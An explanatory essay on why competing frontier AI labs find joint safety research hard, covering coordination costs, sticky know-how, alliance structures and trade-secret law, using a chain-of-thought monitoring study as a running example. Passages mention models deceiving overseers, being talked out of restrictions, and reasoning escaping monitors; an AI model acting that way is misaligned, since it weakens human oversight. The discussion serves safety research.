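# Coordination Costs and Trade Secrets as Barriers to Joint AI Safety Research

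## What joint safety research asks of competing companies

In joint AI safety research, two or more organisations contribute people, models, data, methods or results to work on making AI systems safe. The most important organisations here are the frontier labs, the companies that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Frontier labs compete for customers, researchers and investment, and each has safety teams that work mostly on its own models.

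The companies say they want to do more of this work together. In September 2026 OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said the company had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026). Companies that try to work together repeatedly face two obstacles. Coordinating work across separate organisations takes time and money, and a company that shares its findings with a rival may give it something it can use to win customers.

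Frontier labs do roughly four kinds of safety research. Researchers test models for dangerous behaviour, such as helping someone plan a cyberattack or build a biological weapon, letting users talk them out of their restrictions, or deceiving the people overseeing them. They develop training methods that make good behaviour more likely. The most familiar is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and the model is trained to produce more of the kind they preferred. They build monitors, which check a model's activity as it works and raise an alarm when something looks wrong. They also do interpretability research, studying the numbers inside a model to work out how it arrives at its outputs. These kinds of work overlap, since an interpretability result can become a monitor and a test can become a training target.

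### Forms of joint work, by what each company hands over

Collaboration between AI labs can range from reading a rival's papers to sharing its computers. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, lists seven forms. Two of them, common technical standards and agreements to pause development when a model crosses a danger threshold, are mainly promises about conduct. The standards body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were planning in September 2026, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*, would also mainly involve such promises. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, says it is modeled on FINRA, through which US brokerage firms regulate themselves. The forms that involve research are easiest to compare by what each company has to give up.

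Open publication requires the least from competing companies. A lab publishes a paper that anyone can use, and it alone decides what to leave out. Amazon's safety framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), describes how the company publishes findings at safety conferences and draws on what academic institutions present there. This is joint research only in a loose sense, because the participants don't have to agree on anything.

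A co-authored position paper takes staff time and some negotiation over wording, but it requires companies to disclose little because they can argue for a view without sharing unpublished results. One such paper, *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025), has 41 authors, including researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Amazon, the UK government's AI Security Institute and several independent research groups.

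The next form of joint research is cross-evaluation, in which each lab runs its own safety tests on the other's released models. OpenAI and Anthropic did this in 2025, and The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI* reported in September 2026 that the two had come close to a further arrangement. A rival could already use the released models as an ordinary customer. The labs exchange knowledge of how the models fail and some idea of what each tester thinks is worth testing. Felstead sees the restriction to public models as a weakness of the 2025 exercise, and it is one if the aim is to find problems before customers have the product.

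Companies that exchange information about incidents and threats have to tell rivals things the public does not know, some of them embarrassing, such as a near-miss inside the company, a new way around safeguards, or a dangerous ability found in testing. Companies that signed voluntary commitments at the White House in 2023 promised to work toward sharing such information with one another and with governments. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), which scores companies on those promises, specifies that information shared with other companies should go beyond what the company has already made public. One channel is the Frontier Model Forum, an industry non-profit whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. It announced an information-sharing agreement in March 2025, though Felstead found very few public details about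 how the sharing works.

Giving a rival access to unreleased models and unpublished methods is a much bigger step. The rival sees what the company plans to sell in a few months, or learns a technique that nobody else has. In return, both companies can look for safety problems while there is still time to retrain the model or hold it back.

In the most extensive collaborations, companies pool staff and computing power in a single project, perhaps one that builds models purely for safety experiments. Felstead argues that sharing computing power would allow faster and more intensive testing, help smaller labs, and protect safety work when resources are tight, but gives no example of frontier labs doing so. Governments have gone further than companies in pooling resources. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*,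 cite the International Space Station and the fusion-energy project ITER. Rival powers fund ITER together because of its enormous cost, and it was nine years behind schedule when the paper was written.

### Why do it at all?

The simplest argument for joint safety research is that it keeps scarce researchers from duplicating work. If several labs each build a test for the same danger, most of them are redoing what another lab has finished.

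A second argument is that a lab working alone may not be able to tell whether its findings apply to other companies' models. Suppose a lab finds that a certain training method stops its models from deceiving their overseers. The method may work for language models in general, or only with that company's data and training recipe. The lab cannot find out by testing its own models, because they all come out of much the same process. Outsiders can test a rival's released model to some extent, but they cannot retrain it or look inside it.

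The people who test a model often share assumptions with the colleagues who trained it, so they tend not to look where nobody expected a problem. Felstead gives these blind spots as one of the main reasons for labs to test each other's models.

Against all this, duplicated work also catches errors, and a merged project can lose that. Suppose each of two teams has a probability *p* of overlooking some flaw, and let *ρ* be the correlation between their oversights. Then the chance that both overlook it is

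*p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*).

With *p* at 20% and no correlation, both teams miss the flaw 4% of the time. With a correlation of 0.5, they both miss it 12% of the time. If the two teams adopt one shared set of tests and look in the same places, the correlation is 1 and they both miss it 20% of the time, the same as one team alone. These numbers are only illustrative, but real labs surely fall somewhere between the extremes, since they hire from the same universities and read the same papers.

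So duplication is useful, but much less so when labs keep their results secret. If Lab B discovers that a popular safety test is broken and never tells anyone, Lab A goes on using it. The 4% figure holds only if whoever finds the flaw reports it. This makes cross-evaluation more attractive than its modest place in the list suggests, since each lab brings its own tests and both see the results. A single common test suite saves more labour but loses most of the benefit of a second check.

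### Coordination costs and appropriation concerns

The names for the two barriers come from research on business alliances. Gulati and Singh (1998), in *The architecture of cooperation*, examined twenty years of alliance announcements in three worldwide industries to learn why some partners set up much heavier controls over their joint work than others. Their findings suggest that the level of control depended on the coordination costs the partners anticipated and on their appropriation concerns.

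A coordination cost is the time, money and delay involved in making separate organisations' work fit together, even when they all act in good faith. An appropriation concern is a firm's fear that a partner will use what it learns from the firm to compete against that firm.

Conflicting interests and poor coordination are easy to confuse, since either can stop a joint project from happening. *The Two Facets of Collaboration* (Gulati, Wohlgezogen and Zhelyazkov, 2012) argues that scholars of alliances neglected coordination for years. Some studies find that well over half of alliances fail, and most of the literature blamed conflicting interests: partners who contributed less than they promised, exploited a strong bargaining position, or misappropriated what the other side brought. Gulati and colleagues accept that these things happen, but argue that partners whose interests align perfectly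 still have to settle "who will do what by when and how", and that well-meaning organisations are often bad at it. Different people may even handle the two problems, with senior managers and lawyers guarding against a partner's bad behaviour while more junior staff work out how to get the job done.

(The vocabulary is a mess. Bucknall and colleagues use "coordination" for parties that share a goal and pursue it separately, in parallel, and they call joint work "collaboration". Here a coordination cost always means the cost of fitting joint work together.)

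The example of chain-of-thought monitoring helps distinguish the barriers. Many current models write out intermediate steps, called the chain of thought, before they give an answer. A monitor, usually another AI model, can read this text and flag signs that the first model is about to misbehave. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) explains that on hard enough tasks a model needs the written steps to reach its answer, so the monitor has something to read. It warns that changes in training or model design could end this. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) reports that recent models' ability to solve problems without writing anything down already casts doubt on the method's future, though its experiments also suggest that developers can train models to stay easier to monitor.

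Suppose Lab A has a monitor that works well on its own models, and Lab A and Lab B want to learn whether it also works on Lab B's.

Joint safety research would be slow and expensive even if the labs trusted each other completely. They would still have to agree on what counts as misbehaviour and which tasks to use, and engineers would have to make one company's test software run on the other's systems. Lab B's model may write in a clipped shorthand that Lab A's monitor has never processed. The labs may also measure success differently. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* calls efficient measurement an open problem and proposes legibility (whether a reader can follow the text) and coverage (whether the text contains the reasoning that led to the answer) as stand-ins. If Lab B releases a new version of its model halfway through the project, the early results will no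 longer describe the product that people are using.

Now assume the reverse, that meetings, contracts and engineering cost nothing and take no time, but the labs are ordinary competitors. Lab A still has to decide whether to hand over its monitor and the examples used to build it, which amount to a catalogue of ways in which Lab A's models have misbehaved. Lab B has to supply its model's written reasoning in bulk. A competitor could use that text for distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another so that it acquires the other's abilities. Some of what they exchange may be a trade secret, roughly information that is valuable because others do not have it and that its owner takes care to protect. Even the final score is sensitive, because Lab A could learn from a poor one that a rival's product has a weakness.

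Labelling research as "safety" does not help much either, because safety work can have commercial value. Bucknall and colleagues cite reinforcement learning from human feedback as a safety technique that also improved model performance. Much depends on whether a company can separate the safety content from everything else it knows. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, the devices that block unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon. According to Bucknall and colleagues, this was possible partly because the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing anything sensitive about the weapons. Lab A's monitor is probably harder to share in this way, because it was developed around the behaviour of Lab A's own models.

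The two barriers have different causes, but they tend to grow together as the research question gets more interesting. Suppose the monitor catches 90% of misbehaviour in Lab A's model and 60% in Lab B's. Both labs will want to know why. *Monitorability Is Trainable* distinguishes three ways this kind of monitoring can fail: the written reasoning omits the relevant information, the reasoning includes it in a form that readers cannot easily understand, or the monitor draws the wrong conclusion from reasoning that states it clearly. To find out which happened, researchers from both companies would have to go through the raw text from Lab B's model alongside the monitor's verdicts, case by case. That takes more joint work than producing the scores did, and it exposes more of both companies' proprietary information. Lab B could black out the sensitive passages first, but somebody would have to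 decide which passages those are, and Lab A could no longer easily tell whether the model or Lab B had left something out.

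## How costs grow when research crosses organisational boundaries

Lab A and Lab B would spend time and money on their monitoring study well before either of them ran a test. Even if they trusted each other completely and lost no time worrying about secrets, they would face tasks that a single company can skip or settle informally. *University-industry collaboration in Italy* (2018), a study of all 68 Italian universities, lists the ones that arise when academics work with companies: negotiating aims, choosing methods, dealing with the results, and arranging meetings. Two frontier labs would have those and several more.

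### Before the research starts

Lab A has to find out that Lab B has a suitable model and a team with time to spare. Gulati and colleagues suggest that, besides goodwill, firms want partners who are good at working with outsiders, which they can judge from past alliances, and whose processes and vocabulary resemble their own. But Lab A wants a partner in order to test whether the monitor works on language models in general. A lab with an unusual training process would give the most informative test, but its engineers would probably have the least in common with Lab A's. Firms seem to compromise by choosing partners that are moderately similar to themselves.

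Next they need to agree on a research question. Lab A wants to know whether its monitor works elsewhere, while Lab B may care more about whether a recent change in training has made its model's reasoning harder to read. One experiment may not answer both questions. They also have to agree on whose names go first, which company announces the result, and whether the paper still comes out if Lab B's model does badly.

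A project can also fail because its participants are too polite. According to *International Research Collaboration* (2018), participants in projects that span countries may keep their disagreements to themselves and defer to the lead author. If that happened in joint AI safety research, the labs would lose the independent second opinion that was much of the reason for involving another organisation.

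Joint research also requires a contract. Outside lawyers can supply the clauses that guard against a partner's bad behaviour, which are often boilerplate, but the clauses that organise the work are specific to the task, and Gulati and colleagues note that the knowledge needed to write them usually lies with managers. People who could be running the project therefore spend their time drafting the agreement. The two kinds of clause can also conflict, because strict, punitive rules about ownership discourage the open exchange that research needs. Each company's lawyers, security staff and research managers must approve the result, so the slowest approval delays the whole project.

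The last cost is secure access, which is easy to underestimate. If Lab A's engineers are to run the monitor on Lab B's systems, Lab B has to create accounts, set up machines from which nobody can copy the model, and have its security team check the arrangement. If an engineer has to wait two weeks for permission, Lab A still pays for that time. Lab B could avoid this by running everything itself, but its engineers would then have to learn to use Lab A's software.

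### Making the pieces fit

Suppose the labs complete these steps and find, as in the earlier example, that the monitor catches 90% of misbehaviour in Lab A's model and 60% in Lab B's. They can't yet compare the two numbers. A monitor typically gives each transcript a suspicion score, and its developers choose a cut-off above which it raises an alarm. Say Lab A chose a cut-off that wrongly flags 5% of harmless transcripts from its own model, but Lab B's model writes in a clipped shorthand that lowers all the scores, so the same cut-off flags only 1% of its harmless transcripts. The lower scores also make the monitor miss more of Lab B's real misbehaviour, so part of the gap between 90% and 60% comes from the cut-off rather than from how well the monitor understands the text.

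To fix this, the labs have to choose a new cut-off for Lab B's model, so that false alarms are equally common for both. They need transcripts that people have checked and found harmless, and a lot of them. The number required to measure a rate *r* to within a margin *m*, with 95% confidence, is roughly

1.96² × *r*(1 − *r*) / *m*².

Estimating a rate of 5% with a margin of one percentage point takes about 1,800 transcripts. At five minutes each, reading them takes 150 hours, or 300 if both companies read every transcript to make sure they mean the same thing by "harmless". A lab testing its own model would also need checked transcripts, but it would probably have them already.

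How the labs divide the work affects how much they have to talk. Von Hippel (1994), in *"Sticky Information" and the Locus of Problem Solving*, imagines two firms designing an aircraft. If one designs the body and the other the engine, each can work independently for long stretches. If one designs the front half of both the body and the engine and the other designs the back half, many of each firm's decisions will force changes on the other. The monitoring study starts out like the first division, with Lab A maintaining the monitor and Lab B running it and reporting scores. Once the labs ask why the monitor missed particular cases, the study looks more like the second, because every miss depends on both the model's output and how the monitor processed it.

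Gulati and colleagues trace many coordination failures to planners who divide up tasks too crudely and underestimate how much the tasks depend on each other. Planners commonly pay little attention to coordination at the outset, which leaves project staff to improvise. Differences in company culture make this worse, since the two sides may disagree even about which dependencies matter. Inertia can block a fix that everyone has agreed on, because a company's routines and equipment are hard to change. A manager can order a change within one company, but partners usually have to negotiate it. If Lab B updates its model halfway through a project, for example, the labs have to reopen their agreement.

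At the end, each side's lawyers and managers review the text. Heavy review also happens outside companies. *Not Just a Matter of Time*, on how scientific fields communicate, notes that dozens of internal reviewers may read a report from a large particle-physics collaboration before it becomes public. But the work can grow faster than the number of reviewers. Suppose each reviewer has a 20% chance of asking for a change in any round, and every change sends the text back to everybody. With *m* reviewers, the probability that a round produces no changes is 0.8^*m*, so the expected number of rounds is 1/0.8^*m*. One lab with two reviewers needs about 1.6 rounds, two labs with two reviewers each need 2.4, and five labs need 9.3. Real reviewers get tired and let things go, so the last figure is surely too high, but the pattern will be familiar to anyone who has needed several legal departments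 to approve the same text.

### Know-how that doesn't travel well

The monitor itself is software, so Lab A can copy it to Lab B in seconds. Economists have often assumed that other information is also easy to transfer. Kenneth Arrow, whom von Hippel quotes, wrote in 1962 that the cost of transmitting a body of information is frequently very low.

Teece (1977), in *Technology transfer by multinational firms*, measured the cost of moving manufacturing technology from plants in one country to plants in another, defined as the value of the resources used in a successful transfer. By von Hippel's account, Teece studied 26 projects and counted the cost of passing on and absorbing know-how such as manufacturing procedures and quality control, excluding whatever the machines, blueprints and specifications already contained. This cost averaged 19% of the project total and ranged from 2% to 59%. Von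 Hippel counts this among the studies in which both sides cooperated fully, so the figure is close to a pure coordination cost.

Because AI labs are not building factories, the 19% figure should not be applied to them. The range is more informative. Some know-how costs almost nothing to pass on and some takes more than half of the budget, and a lab planning a joint project may not know in advance which kind it has.

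Von Hippel calls information that is expensive to transfer "sticky". He defines stickiness as the extra expenditure needed to move a piece of information to a particular place in a form that a particular person can use. Stickiness therefore depends on the recipient as well as the information, so the same monitor would be stickier for a university group with no experience of monitoring than for another frontier lab.

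Information is sticky partly because skilled people often can't list everything they know, and partly because no one can tell beforehand which details will matter. Von Hippel quotes a scientist on the trouble with copying a gravitational-wave detector, whose original builder may forget to mention that the technician always weighs down the glued parts with a copy of the journal *Physical Review*. Lab A's monitor probably also depends on details that aren't in the code. Perhaps an engineer learned to discard transcripts over a certain length, or the team settled borderline cases by asking one colleague whose judgement everybody trusted.

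When each side holds sticky information, the work tends to move back and forth between them. Tyre and von Hippel followed the diagnosis of 27 breakdowns in machines that assembled circuit boards. Engineers drove two or three hours between the factory that used a machine and the laboratory that had designed it, and the work moved between the two sites about twice per problem on average, and up to seven times. Each fact they needed from the factory was easy to send, but they couldn't tell which facts they needed until they had tried something. The only alternative to moving back and forth was to send the laboratory a description of practically the whole factory.

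Lab A and Lab B would probably fall into the same routine, with Lab B running the monitor, sending back a few puzzling cases, getting a revised version and running it again. According to von Hippel, this takes less work than moving everything to one place only if the results the labs exchange are easier to transfer than the knowledge behind them. Scores easily meet that condition, but puzzling cases may not if Lab A can't make sense of them without knowing how Lab B trained the model.

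A company can also invest in making its know-how less sticky by writing it down or building it into a tool. For example, customers ordering custom computer chips used to describe what they wanted, wait for a prototype, find the faults and start again. The manufacturers then built the constraints of their production process into design software, so customers could do the trial and error themselves. The investment made sense because the same manufacturing knowledge was useful to every customer, while each customer's needs were relevant only once, so with *n* customers the incentive was *n* times as large.

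By this reasoning, Lab A has little reason to document its monitor carefully for a single partner and more reason to do it for five. But a chip manufacturer is paid by its customers, while Lab A would bear the cost of documentation that mostly benefited other labs. Making the know-how easier to use would also make it easier to take. Von Hippel points out that stickiness helps firms keep valuable information from competitors, so spending money to reduce coordination costs can make trade secrets a bigger barrier to joint research.

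### Adding partners

Everything so far has involved two labs. If every pair of partners needs its own agreement, then *n* partners need *n*(*n* − 1)/2 of them. Two labs need one, five need ten, and ten need 45. Cummings (2018), in *Funding Team Science*, a review of research on the size of scientific teams, counts the links between individual team members in the same way. (The review calls this growth exponential. It is quadratic, which is bad enough.)

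Alternatively, each partner can sign a single agreement with a common hub, such as an industry body. Then *n* partners need *n* agreements, so five labs need five instead of ten. A sixth lab can join by signing one agreement instead of five.

The hub costs money too. Somebody has to set up a legal entity, hire staff who can understand the research, run secure computer systems and organise the meetings at which members argue about what the hub may do. Let *c* be the cost of an agreement between two labs, *h* the cost of an agreement between a lab and the hub, and *F* the cost of the hub itself. The hub saves money when

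*F* + *nh* < *cn*(*n* − 1)/2.

If the two kinds of agreement cost the same, a hub for three labs can't save anything, since there are three agreements either way. A hub for five labs saves money if *F*, the cost of the hub itself, is less than the cost of five agreements. For ten labs, *F* must be less than the cost of 35. Most of *F* recurs every year. A five-lab hub that costs as much to run each year as one agreement would use up its savings in five years, unless the labs would have had to renegotiate their separate agreements anyway.

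Counting agreements also slightly overstates the hub's advantage. Two labs that negotiate directly can tailor the terms to their project, while a hub generally needs one set of rules that every member can accept, and the most cautious member may in effect decide what those rules are.

A hub also does little to make sticky information easier to transfer. Von Hippel describes a study by Mowery and Rosenberg of all the projects that three large American contract-research organisations carried out between 1900 and 1940. Most of the projects needed relatively little knowledge specific to the client, and Mowery and Rosenberg reasoned that companies had kept projects that needed more of it in their own laboratories. A hub for AI safety would probably end up with a similar mix. It could pass on a warning or run a standard test, but if Lab A's know-how is hard to explain to Lab B, Lab A would have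 to explain it to the hub, which would then have to explain it to Lab B.

Large groups can work well if their members don't all need to coordinate closely. *When Excellence Stops Producing Knowledge* (2026), a practitioner's essay on research funding, contrasts open communities, where people contribute separate pieces, with consortia that must deliver one integrated result on a fixed schedule. It estimates that a consortium of roughly five to ten partners can often still coordinate directly, but that past some threshold coordination becomes largely for show. It suggests warning signs such as a rising ratio of coordination staff to research staff, or more pages of minutes for each piece of research. These are one practitioner's observations, but they are easy to check.

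There are only a handful of frontier labs, so they sit at or below the bottom of that range. Their main problem is probably the time and effort each agreement takes, rather than the quadratic growth in the number of agreements. Ten agreements would be manageable if each were quick. A hub helps with this only if it also makes each agreement simpler, for instance through standing terms that the labs can reuse.

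### How companies organise alliances when they expect trouble

If coordination is this expensive, companies should be expected to plan for it, and the alliances Gulati and Singh studied suggest that they do. They trace these costs to tasks that depend on each other across company boundaries, and to the complexity of the activities the partners have to complete jointly or separately.

Gulati and Singh sorted the alliances by how much hierarchical control each structure involved, meaning how closely it resembled a single company with a chain of command. Gulati and colleagues describe structures ranging from an ordinary contract, the least hierarchical, through one partner buying a minority stake in the other, to a joint venture, the most hierarchical. A joint venture is a separate company that the partners own together, with its own staff and procedures. Its managers can settle disagreements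 by making a decision, which two companies with a contract cannot do. However, a joint venture ties up capital and is expensive to leave.

The link between expected coordination costs and the level of control is good evidence that managers take coordination seriously as a separate problem. But the study could include only alliances that firms had announced, so it would have missed the cases where coordination costs did the most damage, such as a project that two companies dropped because it looked too hard to coordinate.

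Outsiders also can't easily tell whether firms wanted control to prevent cheating or to get the work done. Alliances that involve a lot of research often take the form of joint ventures, and Gulati and colleagues point out that either motive could explain this. Research is hard to monitor, which makes cheating easier, and research tasks depend on each other in ways that are hard to predict. They find clearer evidence in a study of contract clauses by Vanneste and Puranam. Some studies find that partners who have worked together before write longer contracts, although their trust in each other should lead to shorter ones if contracts are mainly a defence against cheating. Vanneste and Puranam counted clauses about coordination separately from clauses against cheating, and found that only the coordination clauses increased with experience of the partner. Companies seem to learn what goes wrong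 and write it into the next contract.

*Alliance structuring behavior* reports that firms' previous experience with a partner had a clearer influence on the structure they chose than the type of alliance did. It also reports that the bureaucratic costs of heavier structures may sometimes outweigh their benefits. *Governing Collaborative Activity* notes that earlier research offered limited guidance on whether the choice of structure affects performance. The alliance literature therefore offers more evidence about what managers expect than about whether the structures they choose work.

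### What happened in university research

The most relevant evidence on results comes from universities. In *Collaborative Research Across Disciplinary and Organizational Boundaries*, Cummings and Kiesler (2005) studied 62 collaborations that the US National Science Foundation had supported through one program in 1998 and 1999. They compared projects led by researchers from several disciplines with projects led by researchers from several universities. Projects with more universities were significantly less well coordinated and reported fewer good outcomes, while projects with more disciplines reported as many good outcomes as those with fewer. Bringing the researchers together in person helped only slightly.

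The larger study, *Coordination costs and project outcomes in multi-university collaborations* (Cummings and Kiesler, 2007), covered 491 projects. It measured outcomes such as new knowledge, new tools and student training, and coordination activities such as dividing responsibility among investigators and passing knowledge between them. Projects that used more of these coordination activities had better outcomes, but projects involving more universities used fewer of them and had worse outcomes.

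Cummings and Kiesler then used a mediation analysis to test whether the missing coordination explained the worse outcomes. The simplest version of this analysis estimates how much coordination changes with each extra university (*a*), how much outcomes change with each extra unit of coordination (*b*), and how much outcomes change with each extra university when coordination stays the same (*d*). The total effect of an extra university is then *d* + *ab*. If *ab* makes up most of the total, projects with more universities do worse mainly because they coordinate less. Cummings and Kiesler found that insufficient coordination did explain the negative relationship between the number of universities and project outcomes.

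The multi-university teams coordinated less, presumably because it was harder, and their projects suffered. "Coordination cost" is an odd name for this problem, because the teams didn't run out of research money by spending more on coordination. A lab that looked only at the hours its staff spent in meetings with partners would miss the problem, and might even take a low number as a good sign.

If *b* is a causal effect, the finding implies that a joint project could do as well as any other as long as somebody made sure the coordination happened. But *b* may not be causal. Perhaps enthusiastic researchers both talk to each other more and produce more. Looking back in *Funding Team Science*, Cummings classes both studies as weak evidence of causation and says that no published research on science teams had provided strong evidence either way.

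Funding panels' preferences could explain part of the result. According to the review, among proposals that reviewers had rated equally good, panels favoured those with more people and more universities. Some multi-university projects may therefore have been funded with weaker proposals than single-university projects needed, and would probably have done worse however well they coordinated.

Much larger studies seem to contradict the two surveys, but they include only teams that published something. Some of these studies cover tens of millions of publications and find that bigger teams produce more papers and more citations. *Is together better?* (2018), which examines papers from one large American university, finds that work by authors at several institutions also tends to get more citations. A collaboration that fell apart over its data-sharing agreement before publishing would not appear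 in such data. The surveys of funded projects have less of this problem, though they also miss teams that gave up before they got a grant.

The results can also be reconciled, because a big team can produce more in total while each additional member contributes less. A later study by Cummings, Kiesler and others, which followed research groups over time, found that the benefit of adding people shrank as a group drew on more disciplines and more institutions. Cummings gives the example of a funder with $1.5 million who can support either one team of fifteen or three teams of five. The big team will probably publish more if its members can work fairly independently, but the three small teams probably will if the tasks are complex and depend on each other. For AI labs, this favours joint projects in which each company runs the same test on its own models over projects in which everyone has to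 examine the same failures together.

### Would frontier labs do better than universities?

In some ways, companies should find it easier than universities to coordinate joint research. A frontier lab can assign a full-time project manager, while a professor has classes to teach. Companies can also set priorities for their staff, which universities generally can't do to the same extent.

The effect of distance is harder to judge. *Coordination and Success in Multidisciplinary Scientific Collaborations*, a 2003 conference paper by Cummings and Kiesler on the same 62 projects, described the problem as one of geographic dispersion, while the 2005 article described it in terms of the number of universities. The two usually go together, so it is difficult to say which did the harm. The distinction matters for AI labs. OpenAI and Anthropic both have their headquarters in San Francisco, so if distance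 was the main problem, their researchers could avoid much of it by meeting in person. Being close would help much less if the problem was working under two institutions' rules.

Better tools have presumably made it easier to collaborate at a distance since 1998. Researchers can now talk by video and edit the same document or code at the same time, but these tools don't shorten the wait for a legal department's answer.

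Labs also face difficulties that the university projects in these studies did not. The university projects already had grants, so their members had found each other, agreed on a plan and secured outside funding. Labs must first find partners and agree on a plan, usually at their own expense. The university researchers were also mostly free to share what they knew. Knowledge transfer was one of the activities that best predicted success in the study of 491 projects, and it is the activity that confidentiality rules restrict most. On balance, the university results probably understate the difficulty for frontier labs, but they can't establish precisely by how much. The surveys also relied on researchers' reports about their own projects, which may be too favourable when the researchers have a grant to renew.

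AI agents could take over a good part of the work. An agent can adapt one company's test software to another's systems, do a first reading of 1,800 transcripts, and write missing documentation. *When Excellence Stops Producing Knowledge* warns that AI-mediated coordination brings a new risk. Between rival labs, one such risk is that the agent would need access to both companies' systems.

The savings also have a limit. Suppose engineering and transcript checking make up 60% of the cost of a joint project, and agents cut that part by nine tenths. The total falls to 46% of what it was, and most of what remains is negotiation, approval and review, where somebody has to take responsibility on a company's behalf. The same agents also speed up the research each lab does alone, so a lab that waits six weeks for a partner's signature gives up more of its own work than it would have without them.

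## What AI companies keep secret and how safety findings reveal it

When a legal department takes six weeks to approve a joint project, it spends some of that time working out what the company would be giving away, much of which will be trade secrets. The law protects trade secrets only while they stay secret, so a company that shares one carelessly can permanently lose that protection.

### The legal test

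In the United States, the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 lets companies sue in federal court when someone misappropriates their trade secrets. Under the United States Code's *Definitions* (2021), almost any business, scientific or technical information, including methods and computer code, can be a trade secret if its owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret. The information must also have actual or potential economic value because others who could profit from it do not generally know it and cannot readily discover it by proper means.

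The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2016/943 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016) sets a similar three-part test for trade secrets. The information must not be generally known or easily accessible to people who normally deal with that kind of information. It must have commercial value because it is secret, and whoever lawfully controls it must have taken reasonable steps to keep it secret.

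Lab A's monitor would very probably qualify as a trade secret under both definitions. Even a record of failed monitors might qualify, since the preamble to the European Union's directive treats information as commercially valuable if its loss would harm the holder's scientific potential or ability to compete. Neither definition excludes safety research. The directive protects people who disclose a secret to expose misconduct or illegal activity, but disclosing a discovery about how to monitor a model would not normally expose either.

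The requirement to take reasonable steps makes casual sharing dangerous. The law firm Winston & Strawn's *EU Trade Secrets Directive* warns that information may lose its protection if a company can't show that it took such steps, and notes that the directive doesn't specify what they are. Suppose Lab A's safety team, with its managers' approval, sends the monitor to Lab B without a confidentiality agreement. Lab B may then be free to use the monitor and pass it on to Lab C. Once most labs have it, it no longer meets the definition of a secret, and Lab A can't fix this by asking for the file back. US law offers some protection when a person learns a secret by accident or mistake, but Lab A sent the monitor on purpose.

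A trade secret gives a company no exclusive right to an idea, whereas a patent holder publishes the invention but can stop others from using it for some years. Rivals may use a trade secret if they discover it independently or work it out by reverse engineering, which means studying a lawfully obtained product to learn how it works. In the EU, a contract can forbid reverse engineering.

### What a non-disclosure agreement secures

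In a non-disclosure agreement (NDA), the recipient promises to keep information confidential and usually to use it only for an agreed purpose. If Lab A shares a trade secret with Lab B under an NDA, the signed agreement helps Lab A show that it took reasonable steps to keep the information secret. It also gives Lab B a duty of secrecy. Under the United States Code, Lab B commits misappropriation if it uses the secret without consent while knowing that it acquired the secret under such a duty.

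An NDA can't make Lab B's engineers forget what they learn about Lab A's work. If they learn that Lab A spent four months on a type of monitor that never worked, Lab B can skip those four months without copying any code, and nobody outside the company is likely to notice. The Ninth Circuit's *Trade Secret—Defined*, a model instruction for juries in California and other western states, explains that information an employee has memorised can be a trade secret. The EU directive, however, does not count the experience and skills that employees gain in the normal course of their work as trade secrets. After a researcher had spent a year on a joint project, it would be hard to separate their skills from Lab A's secrets.

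If Lab B breaks its promise, Lab A still has to prove it. *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation*, an analysis by the law firm Beck Reed Riden, explains why this is unusually hard in AI. If a salesperson takes a customer list to a competitor and the competitor starts calling those customers, the connection is easy to see. But the use of a stolen training method would show up mainly in the rival's private code and records, and even a model's developers can't fully explain how particular inputs produced particular abilities. A plaintiff can demand internal records once a lawsuit reaches discovery, when both sides must hand over evidence, but it must first allege enough facts to make its accusation plausible.

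Suing also means telling more people the secret. According to the preamble to the European Union's directive, this prospect often deters companies from going to court. Courts can limit who sees the evidence, but the directive requires them to admit at least one person from each side. To sue Lab B over what it knows about the monitor, Lab A would have to explain the monitor in front of someone from Lab B.

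Lab B may not want to learn the secret if it is already building a similar monitor. If it looks at Lab A's design and releases its own version three months later, it will have trouble showing that it didn't copy. Beck Reed Riden describes a 2019 case in which WeRide, a self-driving car company, accused a rival founded by its former chief executive of using stolen code. The rival had demonstrated advanced driving abilities ten weeks after a former employee's last day at WeRide, and an expert for WeRide said that nobody could have developed them independently in that time. The court issued a preliminary injunction, an order that restrains a defendant while the case continues, and noted that implausibly fast development can support a finding of misappropriation. A lab whose AI agents write most of its code might often develop software fast enough to look guilty by this standard.

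Lab B could keep the people building its own monitor away from Lab A's monitor, but they are also the people best qualified to evaluate it.

### Two lawsuits

The most relevant lawsuit between AI companies so far is xAI v. OpenAI. In the summer of 2025, eight employees allegedly left xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, for OpenAI. xAI accused one of them, the engineer Xuechen Li, of uploading its entire source code to a personal account, and another of copying code to his own device. It sued Li in August and OpenAI in September. The September lawsuit alleged broad misappropriation of confidential information, including source code, according to Reuters' *US judge dismisses Musk's xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026).

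Judge Rita Lin dismissed xAI's trade-secret lawsuit against OpenAI in February 2026 but gave xAI a chance to amend it. She dismissed the amended version on June 15 without allowing another amendment. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026) reports her reasoning that asking a new hire about past work is a routine part of recruitment and doesn't amount to encouraging theft. xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit in July, according to MLex's *xAI appealing dismissal of trade-secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). Stanciuc's *OpenAI wants its legal fees from xAI, while Apple comes for OpenAI* (2026) reports that OpenAI, meanwhile, asked the court to make xAI pay $1 million of OpenAI's legal fees. A frontier lab can afford that, though the figure excludes the time its own staff spent on the case.

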